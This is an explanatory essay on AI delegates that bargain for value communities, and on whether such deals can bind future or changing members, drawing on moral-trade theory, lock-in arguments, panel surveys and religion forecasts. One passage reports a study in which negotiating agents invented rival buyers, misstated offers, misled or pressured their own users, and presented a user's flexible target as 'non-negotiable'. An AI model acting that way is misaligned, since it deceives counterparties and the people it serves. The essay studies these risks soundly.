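# Binding Future and Changing Members to Deals Made by an AI Delegate

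## What it means for an AI delegate to bind a community

An AI delegate is an AI system that a person or group has authorised to negotiate and agree terms on their behalf. Existing delegates haggle over second-hand goods and play bargaining games in laboratories. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect later ones to negotiate much larger deals, possibly including how groups with opposed moral views should divide the resources of space. A deal on that scale could stay in force long after the people who authorised it have left or died, and the people who replace them may hold different views. Lawyers and political philosophers have long argued over whether one generation may bind the next by constitution, treaty or religious settlement. AI matters to that argument because it could make long-lasting agreements easier to reach and much harder to undo.

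A value community is a group of people united by what they want the world to be like. A religion is one, and so is a moral movement such as the campaign against factory farming. A community's AI delegate works under a mandate, an instruction that specifies whose preferences to pursue and within what limits. A mandate from a single person hardly needs to state whose preferences those are. A community might write, "Protect as much forest as possible, never give up the oldest forest, and ask us before signing." The limits in that mandate are clear enough, but "us" could mean the members who wrote it or whoever belongs to the community when the terms take effect.

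### Why communities that disagree can both gain

*Moral Trade* (2015), by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and somewhat about global poverty. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities for the poor and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and Paul agrees to stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a large gain on the thing they care about most. A moral trade must be better than the default, meaning what would happen without it, on both parties' moral views. Either friend can end the arrangement at any time, which matters for everything that follows.

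In moral trade, Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, each side has preferences about the other's beliefs, so a deal only narrows a gap that both would rather close. Someone who likes raspberries benefits from neighbours who prefer blueberries, but Victoria would rather Paul shared her view of animals and needed no inducement. Pelc also surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election on deals in which, for instance, a Democrat and a Republican each redirect a political donation to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to such deals, and their main practical worry was whether the other side had been honest about its beliefs and would keep its word. Respondents were considering modest donations, which are a smaller commitment than a community staking its future.

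Two invented communities show how the gain could arise on a larger scale. The Gardeners have 600 members and want wild places left alone. The Builders have 400 members and want there to be many flourishing lives. Both could use the same 1,000 units of future resources for their own purposes, and they can either fight for all of them or send delegates to divide them.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers an evenly matched contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from a fight. If the welfarists instead remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, each side gets roughly 60 for certain. Tomasik expects the terms of such compromises to reflect each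 side's chance of winning, whether or not people think that is fair.

Suppose the Gardeners have a 60 percent chance of winning a fight and the Builders have a 40 percent chance, and their delegates agree on 600 units for the Gardeners and 400 for the Builders. Whether the deal is better than fighting depends on how a community's gains grow with its share. Let *s* be that share as a fraction of the whole, and let complete victory have a value of 100.

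| How value grows | Gardeners: fight | Gardeners: deal | Builders: fight | Builders: deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early units matter most (100√*s*) | 60 | 77 | 40 | 63 |
| Every unit matters equally (100*s*) | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Later units matter most (100*s*²) | 60 | 36 | 40 | 16 |

If the first valley saved matters more to the Gardeners than the six-hundredth, and the Builders' gains diminish in the same way, both communities should take the deal. If later units matter more than earlier ones, both should gamble, though Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. If every unit matters equally, dividing the resources gains nothing unless a fight would waste some of them or a single use of them would serve both sides. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, similarly argues that mutual gains are especially unlikely between outlooks that value resources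 in strict proportion to their quantity and do not discount the future. It makes an exception for "hybrid goods", such as a society that is both blissful and wise.

The Builders may well belong in the middle row, since each additional flourishing life could count for as much as the one before. The Gardeners could still belong in the top row. In that case, the Gardeners do better than the gamble with anything above 360 units (100 × √0.36 = 60), and the Builders with anything above 400. Any split that gives the Gardeners more than 360 units and fewer than 600 makes both groups better off than the gamble. At exactly 600 to 400, the Gardeners take the entire gain. The split they agree on depends on the bargaining, and so on the delegates.

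### How a delegate would bargain

In one plausible design, each community has its own delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator, a separate system controlled by a third party that both sides trust. Each delegate reads what its community has written about its aims, questions members on the points where it is least sure, and builds a model of their preferences. It then works out a strategy and begins negotiating. The mediator can hear private information from each side without passing it on, so it can search for deals that neither side could safely have proposed. When something important comes up and a delegate cannot predict what its community would want, it asks them. At the end, it returns with a proposal and explains what the community would have had to give up to get a better one.

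A party can sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, and no design can remove that incentive completely without also preventing some good deals. High-stakes bargaining needs better security than current systems have. Developers also do not yet know how to make a system reliably serve what its users want on reflection when flattering them would win approval faster.

Simpler delegates already work. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market among 69 of its employees. Its Claude models interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, then bought and sold on their behalf without human sign-off. In the version that counted, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees judged the deals fair. Anthropic also ran parallel markets that randomly assigned each person either the company's strongest model at the time or its smallest. For the same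 item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. The participants were volunteers trading household goods, but a community with a poor delegate could plausibly also accept a worse deal on its 400 units as fair and never find out.

Those employees could not intervene once bargaining began. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user stays involved, using 11,200 runs across seven games and eight models. Some agents had only a written description of their user's preferences. Others had to learn those preferences from a simulated user, who could answer questions and had to approve the final terms. Parties with a user present earned 13.7 percent more on average. About half of that gain remained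 when the user spoke freely only at the start, and none remained when the user just told the agent to carry on as it saw fit.

The agents also behaved worse with a user present. Misconduct toward the other side, such as misstating earlier offers or inventing rival buyers, rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent of negotiations. Agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 percent of negotiations. None of this won them better terms. The rates ranged from 1.6 percent for one of OpenAI's models to 50 percent for Anthropic's small one, so the average is a poor guide to any particular delegate. More directly relevant to mandates, agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in about 17 percent of negotiations with a user present, compared with 3 percent without. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other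 side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

Each agent in these games served one simulated person, so the findings apply to communities only by analogy. The analogy is uncomfortable because someone who will join the Gardeners in forty years cannot answer a delegate's questions or approve its proposal. The delegate has at most a written description of that person, drawn from a forecast of future members.

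### Why the deal could outlast the people who made it

Moral trade requires trust that is harder to establish over longer periods. Ord distinguishes factual trust, that the other party is doing what it promised, from counterfactual trust, that it would not have done the same thing anyway. Inspections, penalties and money in escrow can support factual trust. Contract law can do little for counterfactual trust, because nobody can know what a person would have been doing decades later without the deal. Ord thought this problem smallest among friends, or people of known good character, and over short periods such as a year. It would be far larger in a sixty-year bargain between rival movements.

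AI could considerably increase factual trust. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would allow trades that mutual suspicion now prevents. They also warn that people could use threats in bargaining. Someone indifferent to animals could commit to mistreating them unless a person who cares about animals pays, and the person threatened might then wish the two had never met.

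Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could preserve a set of values exactly and pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They use "lock-in" to mean that an important feature of the long-run future goes from notably uncertain to largely settled, leaving far fewer outcomes with a real chance.

The argument starts from the limits of written text, which preserves only a little of what its writers thought. Nobody can now establish, for example, what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology. An AI system could question a community's founders at length about difficult cases and later judge new cases as they would have. Digital copies also resist decay. If an institution keeps many copies and trusts the majority reading, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies, and copies in distant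 places survive local disasters.

A system that keeps learning about the world might change its aims, even if its original version is stored perfectly. The proposed remedy is to keep consulting that original. For a hard decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of it, present the evidence to each in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. Fresh copies could also supervise the more experienced ones. Succession and generational change have often altered the course of human governments, but these systems would not age or need successors. Groups that disagree could jointly design such systems to embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it.

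All this depends on large assumptions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that, given enough time and effort, people can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. For the longest spans, most of the world's economic and military powers would also have to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They claim that this is feasible but mostly don't address how likely it is. They are confident about storage and defence against outsiders, but less confident about ruling out every source of drift. Tomasik is more doubtful that complex, learning systems could keep their goals intact for billions of years.

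Much of that dispute doesn't have to be settled for a deal between two communities. The deal has to last for decades to outlive its signatories, and ordinary trusts and treaties already last that long. AI could add an enforcer with a fixed interpretation of the terms. Courts and officials tend to reinterpret old agreements as their society changes, but an AI enforcer of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would read the terms as the founders did, however much the members' views had changed. The arrangement need not be completely rigid. An institution can be designed so that only the decisions of certain people can change it, though someone then has to choose those people.

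### Sixty years later

Suppose the Gardeners and the Builders sign a deal that gives the Gardeners 600 units and the Builders 400, and they hand enforcement to such a system. At signing, this split gives each community one unit per member. Sixty years later, few of the signatories are still alive, and the Gardeners have 450 members while the Builders have 550. The same split now gives the Gardeners about 1.33 units per member and the Builders about 0.73, and most people across the two communities want what the Builders want.

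Ord says that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the parties who make the exchange. A Builder born after the signing was not one of them. She can point out that her community would get better terms today, and that Victoria and Paul, unlike her, were free to walk away. A Gardener can reply that the first Builders escaped a 60 percent chance of ending up with nothing, and that they could do so because neither side knew who would later dominate. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes this uncertainty as part of the appeal of early deals.

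The text of the agreement may not settle whom the deal binds, or to what. "The Builders" could mean the 400 people who authorised the delegate, or anyone who ever comes to share their aims. The promise could be for a fixed 400 units, or for one unit per member, the rule that produced that figure.

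## How a community's values change after a deal is signed

In the sixty-year example, only the numbers of Gardeners and Builders changed. Later Gardeners might also want something different than the signatories did. Value drift is any change over time in what a community's members want, whatever the cause. The term doesn't imply that anyone has made a mistake.

A community's values can change in four main ways after a deal is signed. Members can change their minds through reflection, or because someone persuades them. Older members die and younger ones with different views take their place, which demographers call cohort replacement. People also join or leave. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) reports that 35 percent of US adults have switched religion since childhood.

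Only reflection and persuasion require anyone to change their mind. Suppose the 600 Gardeners rate their agreement with "nobody should ever build on wild land" from 0 to 100, and the average at signing is 80. If 100 lukewarm members who average 50 then quit, the average among the remaining 500 rises to 86. The community now looks stricter, although no current or former Gardener has changed their view.

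### Splitting a change into its parts

Public opinion can change because people's opinions change or because the public itself changes. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, shows how to separate the two using repeated surveys, and applies the method to American attitudes on gender roles. In its simplest form, the accounting needs each cohort's share of the membership, *p*, and its average opinion, *m*. The change in the community's average, *M*, is then

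Δ*M* = Σ *p̄* Δ*m* + Σ *m̄* Δ*p*

where Δ means the change between two dates, a bar means the average of the two dates, and Σ means adding up over all cohorts. The first sum is change within cohorts. The second is turnover between them.

Here are the Gardeners at signing and twenty-five years later, with some convenient simplifications about who dies when:

| Cohort | Members at signing | Average score | Members 25 years later | Average score |
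|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older signatories | 200 | 90 | 0 | – |
| Younger signatories | 400 | 75 | 400 | 69 |
| Newcomers | 0 | – | 200 | 57 |
| Whole community | 600 | 80 | 600 | 65 |

The average has fallen by 15 points. The younger signatories make up two-thirds of the community at both dates and their score fell by 6, so change within cohorts contributes ⅔ × (−6) = −4. The older signatories took a third of the membership and a score of 90 with them, and the newcomers replaced that third at 57, so turnover contributes ⅓ × (57 − 90) = −11. (A cohort that is absent at one date counts as having kept the same opinion throughout.)

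Most of this drift therefore comes from people who never authorised the delegate. The 400 younger signatories did authorise it but have partly changed their minds, so their complaint against the deal is different.

The formula doesn't show why either part changed. The 4 points could come from reflection or persuasion, and the 11 from deaths, resignations or recruitment. The first sum can also be misleading if the community surveys a different sample of members each time, because a cohort's average can fall when its strictest members quit. To find out whether individuals have changed, the community has to survey the same people each time, which survey researchers call a panel.

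### Whether adults change their minds for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, three panels of people each took the survey three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour to compare two accounts of how people answer. In the active updating account, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it, so changes tend to last. In the settled dispositions account, a person's answers move away from a stable baseline formed earlier in life, then return to it.

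Three interviews are just enough to tell these apart. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they have settled views, the first two answers should predict it equally well. The model is

E(*y*₃) = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's three answers. β measures how predictable the third answer is overall, and φ gives the weight on the more recent of the earlier two. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 are evidence of updating.

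One of the questions was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes had been noise, about 129 of these people should have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is evidence of a lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample. This question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

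About 40 percent of the 183 measures showed no updating. For most of the 183, less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change in two years, and no measure exceeded 5 percent. Age made a consistent difference on 22 measures, and the people changing were usually young. Some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, showed no sign of updating after age 30.

Among the exceptions, answers to all six questions about gay rights showed people updating their views, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger cohorts replacing older ones. Changes in public behaviour, such as going to church or switching party, lasted better than changes in private attitudes, probably because the people someone meets in a new group help keep them in it. Joining a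 value community such as the Gardeners may therefore be harder to reverse than coming to agree with it.

If a random 1 percent of people made a lasting change every two years, about 26 percent of those who lived through sixty years would have changed at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰), though some of those changes would cancel out. That rate is slow, but four years is a short time to observe someone. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer panels that values shift after major life transitions, and uses six such panels to fit a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* defends the original result with a different statistical method and more than 500 questions. Even tests that favoured finding updating suggested that settled dispositions are the dominant pattern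 in adults.

Part of this dispute is about what to measure. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers reached different conclusions because they asked whether people change when they should have asked how much. If so, both camps can be right, because adults may change a little on many things and a lot on a few.

A more serious limitation here is that the method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone the same way. If all 600 Gardeners became 5 points less strict between two interviews, the constant α would absorb the change and φ would barely change. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this. Random error in people's answers also pushes φ towards 0.5, so the true amount of updating could be somewhat higher than it looks.

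Evidence over longer periods and from other countries mostly supports the importance of turnover. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* reports that most beliefs show little steady change even over four decades. A model in which change comes only from cohorts succeeding one another reproduces much of the change that does occur, including most of the change in attitudes to homosexuality, a subject on which Kiley and Vaisey found that individual Americans changed their views. The two findings are compatible if cohort replacement accounts for most of the change over forty years and individuals also change their views during a few politically charged years. The trials of Argentina's military dictatorship and the restructuring of Japan's armed forces also changed views within cohorts, and nobody drafting a deal decades earlier could have predicted when either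 would happen.

The demographer Norman Ryder called the constant replacement of people "demographic metabolism". *Demographic Strengthening of European Identity* quotes his conclusion that a society of immortals "would resemble a stagnant pond". Later work in that tradition allows for more individual change than Ryder did, but his remark still fits the ageless AI enforcer described in *AGI and Lock-in* fairly well.

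### Forecasting who will belong

A delegate that bargains for projected members needs a forecast of who will belong to the community later. One of the most detailed public forecasts for a value community is Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022), which projects the religious make-up of the United States to 2070.

The model starts from 2020, when Pew estimated that 64 percent of Americans of all ages were Christian, 30 percent had no religious affiliation and 6 percent belonged to other religions. It then accounts for births, deaths and migration. Pew expected Christian women to have 1.9 children on average and unaffiliated women 1.6. Children don't always take on their mother's religion, so Pew surveyed 1,811 pairs of parents and teenagers and found that 83 percent of Christian mothers had Christian teenagers, while 88 percent of unaffiliated mothers had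 unaffiliated ones.

The largest influence is people changing religion after childhood, which Pew estimated using data from more than 15,000 adults. Between the ages of 15 and 29, 31 percent of people raised Christian become unaffiliated, and 21 percent of people raised without a religion become Christian. In some older cohorts, another 7 percent of those raised Christian leave Christianity after 30.

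Pew ran four main scenarios, which differ only in what happens to switching. The figures are percentages of all Americans.

| Switching after 2020 | Christian, 2025 | Unaffiliated, 2025 | Christian, 2070 | Unaffiliated, 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 63 | 31 | 54 | 34 |
| Continues at recent rates | 62 | 32 | 46 | 41 |
| Away from Christianity, rises to a limit | 61 | 32 | 39 | 48 |
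| Away from Christianity, rises without limit | 61 | 32 | 35 | 52 |

The limit in the third scenario keeps the share of people who retain a Christian upbringing from falling below about half, which is roughly the lowest level Pew found in 79 other countries. Pew thought this scenario fitted recent patterns best. It considered a complete stop to religious switching unrealistic but included that scenario to show the effect of age alone. Christians are older on average, so their share falls by 10 percentage points in fifty years even if nobody changes religion.

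Pew also removed the effects of other factors one at a time while keeping religious switching steady. Whether it assumed perfect transmission from mother to child, equal birth rates, no migration or no switching after age 30, the projected Christian share in 2070 stayed between 46 and 48 percent. A community that wants to predict its future should therefore focus mostly on finding out who leaves and who joins.

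The size of each group matters as well as the rate at which its members switch. Among all adults in 2019, 23 percent of those raised Christian had become unaffiliated, and 27 percent of those raised unaffiliated had become Christian. Although the second rate was slightly higher, far more people had been raised Christian, so about 50 million had gone from Christian to unaffiliated and about 8 million had moved the other way. If the rates are equal, the flows become more equal as the two groups approach the same size, and the change slows down. The same would apply to the Gardeners and Builders if they recruited from each other, unless they had agreed not to.

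### What happened next

Pew Research Center's later survey of 36,908 adults, conducted in 2023 and 2024, provides an early test. It found that 62 percent were Christian and 29 percent were religiously unaffiliated. The Christian share had fallen from 78 percent in 2007 but had stayed between 60 and 64 percent since 2019.

The model's projection for Christians was correct after five years, but this is very little evidence about which of the four scenarios is right, because all of them put Christians at 61 to 63 percent in 2025. The gap between them grows to 19 points by 2070. The unaffiliated share was a little below all four projections, which may mean there was less switching than Pew expected. Even that is uncertain, because the survey covers only adults and the model includes children, who are slightly less likely to have a religion.

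Survey results differ by more than the scenarios do. PRRI (2026), another American polling organisation, questioned 40,000 adults during 2025 and found that 66 percent were Christian, 4 points more than Pew found, and 28 percent were unaffiliated. PRRI also found little change from the year before, as did Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*, which puts the unaffiliated at 28 percent of adults in the first half of 2026.

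The levelling off may not last. *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that no cohort has become much more or less religious since 2020. But turnover still pulls the Christian share down, because 80 percent of the oldest adults identify as Christian and only 46 percent of those aged 18 to 24 do. In the scenario without switching, turnover lowers the share by only about a point in the first five years, which a survey could easily miss. For the share to stay level over decades, today's young adults would have to become more religious with age, or a more religious generation would have to follow them.

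Some of the newest adults look slightly more religious than people a few years older. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 30 percent of those born between 2003 and 2006 attended services at least monthly, compared with 24 percent of those born between 1995 and 2002. Pew saw a similar pattern in 2007, when the youngest adults attended about as often as the next group up (52 and 49 percent), but by 2014 their attendance had dropped further. A delegate that surveyed the Gardeners' newest recruits could easily make the mistake of assuming that their enthusiasm would last.

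An older forecast, which Pew published in 2015, did much worse. It assumed that people in every country would keep switching religion at a steady rate, which Pew recognised at the time was probably conservative for the United States. Americans then began leaving religion faster. The forecast had the direction right, but by 2020 the country already looked like the projection for 2050.

None of these models projects what Christians will believe. Pew says that the least committed Christians may leave, which would make the remaining group more devout, or that each generation may be less devout than the last. A delegate would need to know which was happening. Even if it correctly forecast that there would be 450 Gardeners, it would still not know what they wanted.

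### Persuasion by AI

The panel evidence was collected before people could hold long conversations about politics with AI systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political issues with a range of language models. The conversations shifted people's opinions, and part of the shift remained a month later. How the models were trained and prompted affected their persuasiveness more than whether they tailored their arguments to the individual.

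The effect on a whole community depends on how many members take part and how much of the effect lasts. Suppose a campaign reaches half of the Gardeners, moves each member it reaches by 10 points on the 100-point scale, and 40 percent of that movement lasts. The community's average then moves by 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2 points, compared with the 11 points that turnover moved it over twenty-five years in the earlier example. One campaign of this size would be a minor influence, and a rival campaign could cancel it.

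Repetition could change that, since ten campaigns that each left another 2 points behind would shift the average by 20. Later campaigns may well achieve less because the easily persuaded have already moved, and evidence from a one-off conversation can't settle this. It would be more worrying if most members relied on the same assistant, possibly the community's own delegate, and its answers leaned the same way for years. It would then reach almost everyone, with no opposing campaign. Kiley and Vaisey's method would miss a uniform shift like this, so the stability they found is weak evidence against it.

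Persuasion that fades can still matter if it lasts until a vote. When the Gardeners are almost evenly split on whether to approve a deal, a shift of a few points could decide the outcome, and the terms could then stay in force for sixty years. Most of the change that Kiley and Vaisey observed was temporary or error, which is reassuring about people's long-run values but less so about any single vote.

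Persuasion might last longer when aimed at young people, who seem more open to lasting change on at least some questions. In later surveys, the accounting formula would count the effect of a successful campaign among teenagers as cohort replacement, and a community reading the result might wrongly conclude that nobody had been influenced.

### Asking members about their own future

Members may underestimate how much their values will change, so a delegate that asks them what they expect to want later, instead of forecasting it, may get unreliable answers. In *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), adults of all ages expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered having changed over the last ten. They seemed to recognise that they had changed in the past but still thought of their present selves as more or less finished.

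This comparison sets one group's forecast against another group's memory, so the gap could arise because people underestimate future change or because they exaggerate how much they have already changed. Separating these explanations requires a study that records people's forecasts and returns to the same people years later. The strength of the illusion may also vary by topic. People who expect to keep the same view on abortion will usually be right, if Kiley and Vaisey's results hold over longer periods, but they may well be wrong to expect the same priorities after having children.

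Even an accurate answer would cover only current members. That limits its use to roughly the next twenty or thirty years, while signatories still make up much of the community.

### How far ahead a forecast is worth using

Over five or ten years, a community with good records can probably forecast its size and average views reasonably well, because few members will have died and most adults will have kept their opinions. The main danger is a change in the rate at which people leave, which made Pew's 2015 projection inaccurate.

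Forecasters can still make useful predictions about the direction of change over twenty or thirty years, because every member who will be over 30 by then is already alive and surveys can show how the youngest adults differ from the oldest. The speed of change is much less certain. Pew's scenarios for the Christian share in 2050 range from 46 to 57 percent, even though they all assume the same births, deaths and migration.

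After sixty years, almost none of the signatories remain, and a forecast that far ahead is mostly about people who have not been born. Pew's range for 2070 is 19 points wide after only fifty years, and it understates the uncertainty because Pew left out the possibility of a religious revival, which it had no data to model. AI persuasion is another source of change, and there is no comparable record from which to extrapolate its effects. If the Gardeners' delegate is told to bargain for the 450 members expected in sixty years, that figure should come with a wide range, and any description of what those members will want deserves even less confidence.

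## Whose preferences the delegate should represent: current, idealized or projected members

A forecast of future Gardeners matters only if the delegate's mandate is to bargain for them. The mandate could instead be to pursue what members want today, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Delegates with these different mandates can respond differently to the same offer.

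Suppose the Gardeners have kept all 600 of their units as wild land. The Builders want 100 of those units and offer 150 units of developed land in return. Let *w* be the weight the Gardeners put on a unit of wild land and 1 − *w* the weight they put on a unit of developed land, with each unit counting as much as the one before. The exchange changes the value of their holdings by

150(1 − *w*) − 100*w* = 150 − 250*w*

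so they gain only if *w* is below 0.6.

Under a current mandate, the delegate pursues what current members want now. It needs a membership list and honest answers from the people on it. Under an idealized mandate, it pursues what those same people would want after full information and careful reflection. It also needs accurate facts and a procedure for reflection that settles what to tell people, how long they should think, and what to do if they still disagree. Under a projected mandate, it pursues what the predicted members at a later date are predicted to want. This requires a date and forecasts of who will join and leave and what the members at that date will value.

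| Mandate | *w* | Change in value | Answer | Break-even price for 100 wild units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current members | 0.9 | −75 | Refuse | 900 |
| Idealized members | 0.7 | −25 | Refuse | 233 |
| Projected members, in sixty years | 0.5 | +25 | Accept | 100 |

The last column is 100*w*/(1 − *w*), the number of developed units at which each group would be indifferent. Idealized and projected members would both accept 250 units. Current members would want more than 900, but the Builders own only 400, so a delegate representing current members' preferences could never sell the Builders those 100 units.

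### Current members

Current members have authorised the delegate, and they can answer its questions, read its proposal and reject it. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the best-known idealized mandate in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but even he thought that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. People are bad at working out what others would want on reflection, and too ready to interfere for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision.

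The main failure of a current mandate is that it leaves out the people who will live under most of a sixty-year deal. Current members may care about those people, but they may also want things that don't depend on what later members want. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about decisions by people whose values will change, Pettigrew (2018) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on his youthful wish to be a poet, which "was not conditional on its own persistence". Many of the Gardeners' wishes are like this. Someone who wants a forest to be standing in sixty years doesn't stop wanting it after learning that future Gardeners would prefer houses. A value community exists to bring about something in the world, unlike a tennis club, which could reasonably switch to whatever sport its later members enjoy.

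Members' current preferences also depend on their current circumstances. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results at different times. People with little may be largely satisfied with the basics, whereas rich people may value each further unit of resources as much as the last. A poor community that bargains early could therefore accept a deal that its richer successors would reject.

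### Idealized members

People often want things because they are mistaken. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Suppose the Gardeners refuse the Builders' offer partly because they believe a rare bird nests on those 100 units. If the bird left years ago, they would presumably want their delegate to tell them.

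Yudkowsky's proposal goes much further than correcting factual mistakes. He defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He meant it as a starting procedure for a superintelligent AI acting for everyone, so a negotiating mandate for 600 people is a much smaller use of the idea. His essay also gives three reasons to be wary of an extrapolation: the result may be unpredictable (spread), the person's wishes may contradict each other (muddle), or the result may be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance).

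The Gardeners' answer could depend on how far the delegate idealizes their preferences. Correcting the mistake about the bird might lower *w* from 0.9 to 0.8, and members would accept that as soon as they saw the evidence. A year of argument with ecologists and Builders might lower it to 0.7. A simulated thousand years of reflection might lower it to 0.55, and the delegate would then sell the land on behalf of people who would be appalled by the sale. Somebody has to decide where the idealizing stops. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, and that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

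Philosophers had already found problems with similar views called ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed and rational version of that person would advise. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. In a co-written post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous crazy88 sets out Sobel's objections and applies them to extrapolated volition.

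One objection to representing idealized members is that the same person can be idealized in more than one way. A person's outlook changes over time, so a Gardener idealized at 30 may give different and conflicting advice from the same Gardener idealized at 60, and choosing between them looks arbitrary. A community has this problem with every member, in addition to the disagreements between members.

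Sobel's other objections concern what it would take to become fully informed. Perhaps people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life biases their judgment of another. Ten years in a Builder city might change how a Gardener sees life beside a forest. An ideal adviser would then have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and finally recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubts that such an adviser could judge the lives fairly or even stay sane. An adviser used to near-perfection might also decide that the ordinary person they advise would be better off dead. Similarly, an idealized Gardener might conclude that the Gardeners' concerns are so narrow that their community should disband.

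Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* summarises Connie Rosati's criticism, which starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The more full information changes the adviser, the weaker this connection is likely to be. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what an informed self could reliably convey limits what it can reasonably want the actual self to want. This suggests testing whether a delegate can explain an idealized preference to the members who are supposed to have it.

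crazy88's post offers a parliament as a partial answer. The AI system simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. This design allows for conflicting voices and needs no amnesia, but the choice of versions and the voting rule can still determine the result. Suppose 60 percent of the simulated Gardeners put a weight of 0.5 on wild land and 40 percent put 0.9. A majority would vote to accept the Builders' offer. Averaging their weights gives 0.66, so a delegate that went by the average would refuse. The offer is worth 25 to each member of the majority and costs each member of the minority 75.

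As crazy88 notes, the original objections target theories of what a person's good is, which must give a plausible answer in every case. An AI system only needs a usable estimate. This is a fair defence of telling the Gardeners about the bird, but a much weaker one of the simulated thousand years, because nobody could check whether the estimate was any good.

### Whether reflection would bring members together

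An idealized mandate would be easier to use if members came to agree after enough reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people in general would. They accept that reflection could remove some disagreements, since people who disagree about a policy often disagree only about its effects, and AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning.

They don't think today's moral agreement is much evidence of how much would remain after reflection. People with different aims all value health, wealth and autonomy because these are useful for almost any aim. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have barely begun to reflect. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together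 after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

Their main argument has two cases. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, people may come to agree on them but could find them so alien that they don't want to act on them. If morality instead depends on each person's own idealized preferences, people have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who came to think that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and how to produce them. They might also reflect in different ways, for instance by giving different weight to first intuitions and simple theories, or by differing in how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

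This argument sets a demanding standard, because Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would agree closely enough to reach a nearly ideal future. The Gardeners start with more in common, and for this offer they only need to agree on whether *w* is above 0.6. But the walkers also began in the same place, so a shared start doesn't guarantee agreement. An idealized average of 0.7 could mean that everyone is near 0.7, or that half the members are at 0.9 and half at 0.5. In the second case, the delegate would be representing two groups that disagree about whether *w* is above 0.6.

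Those two communities might find it surprisingly hard to compromise. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that two people who both value worship but worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist. Two wings of the Gardeners could also struggle to compromise if one wanted to leave forests alone and the other wanted to manage them to save rare species.

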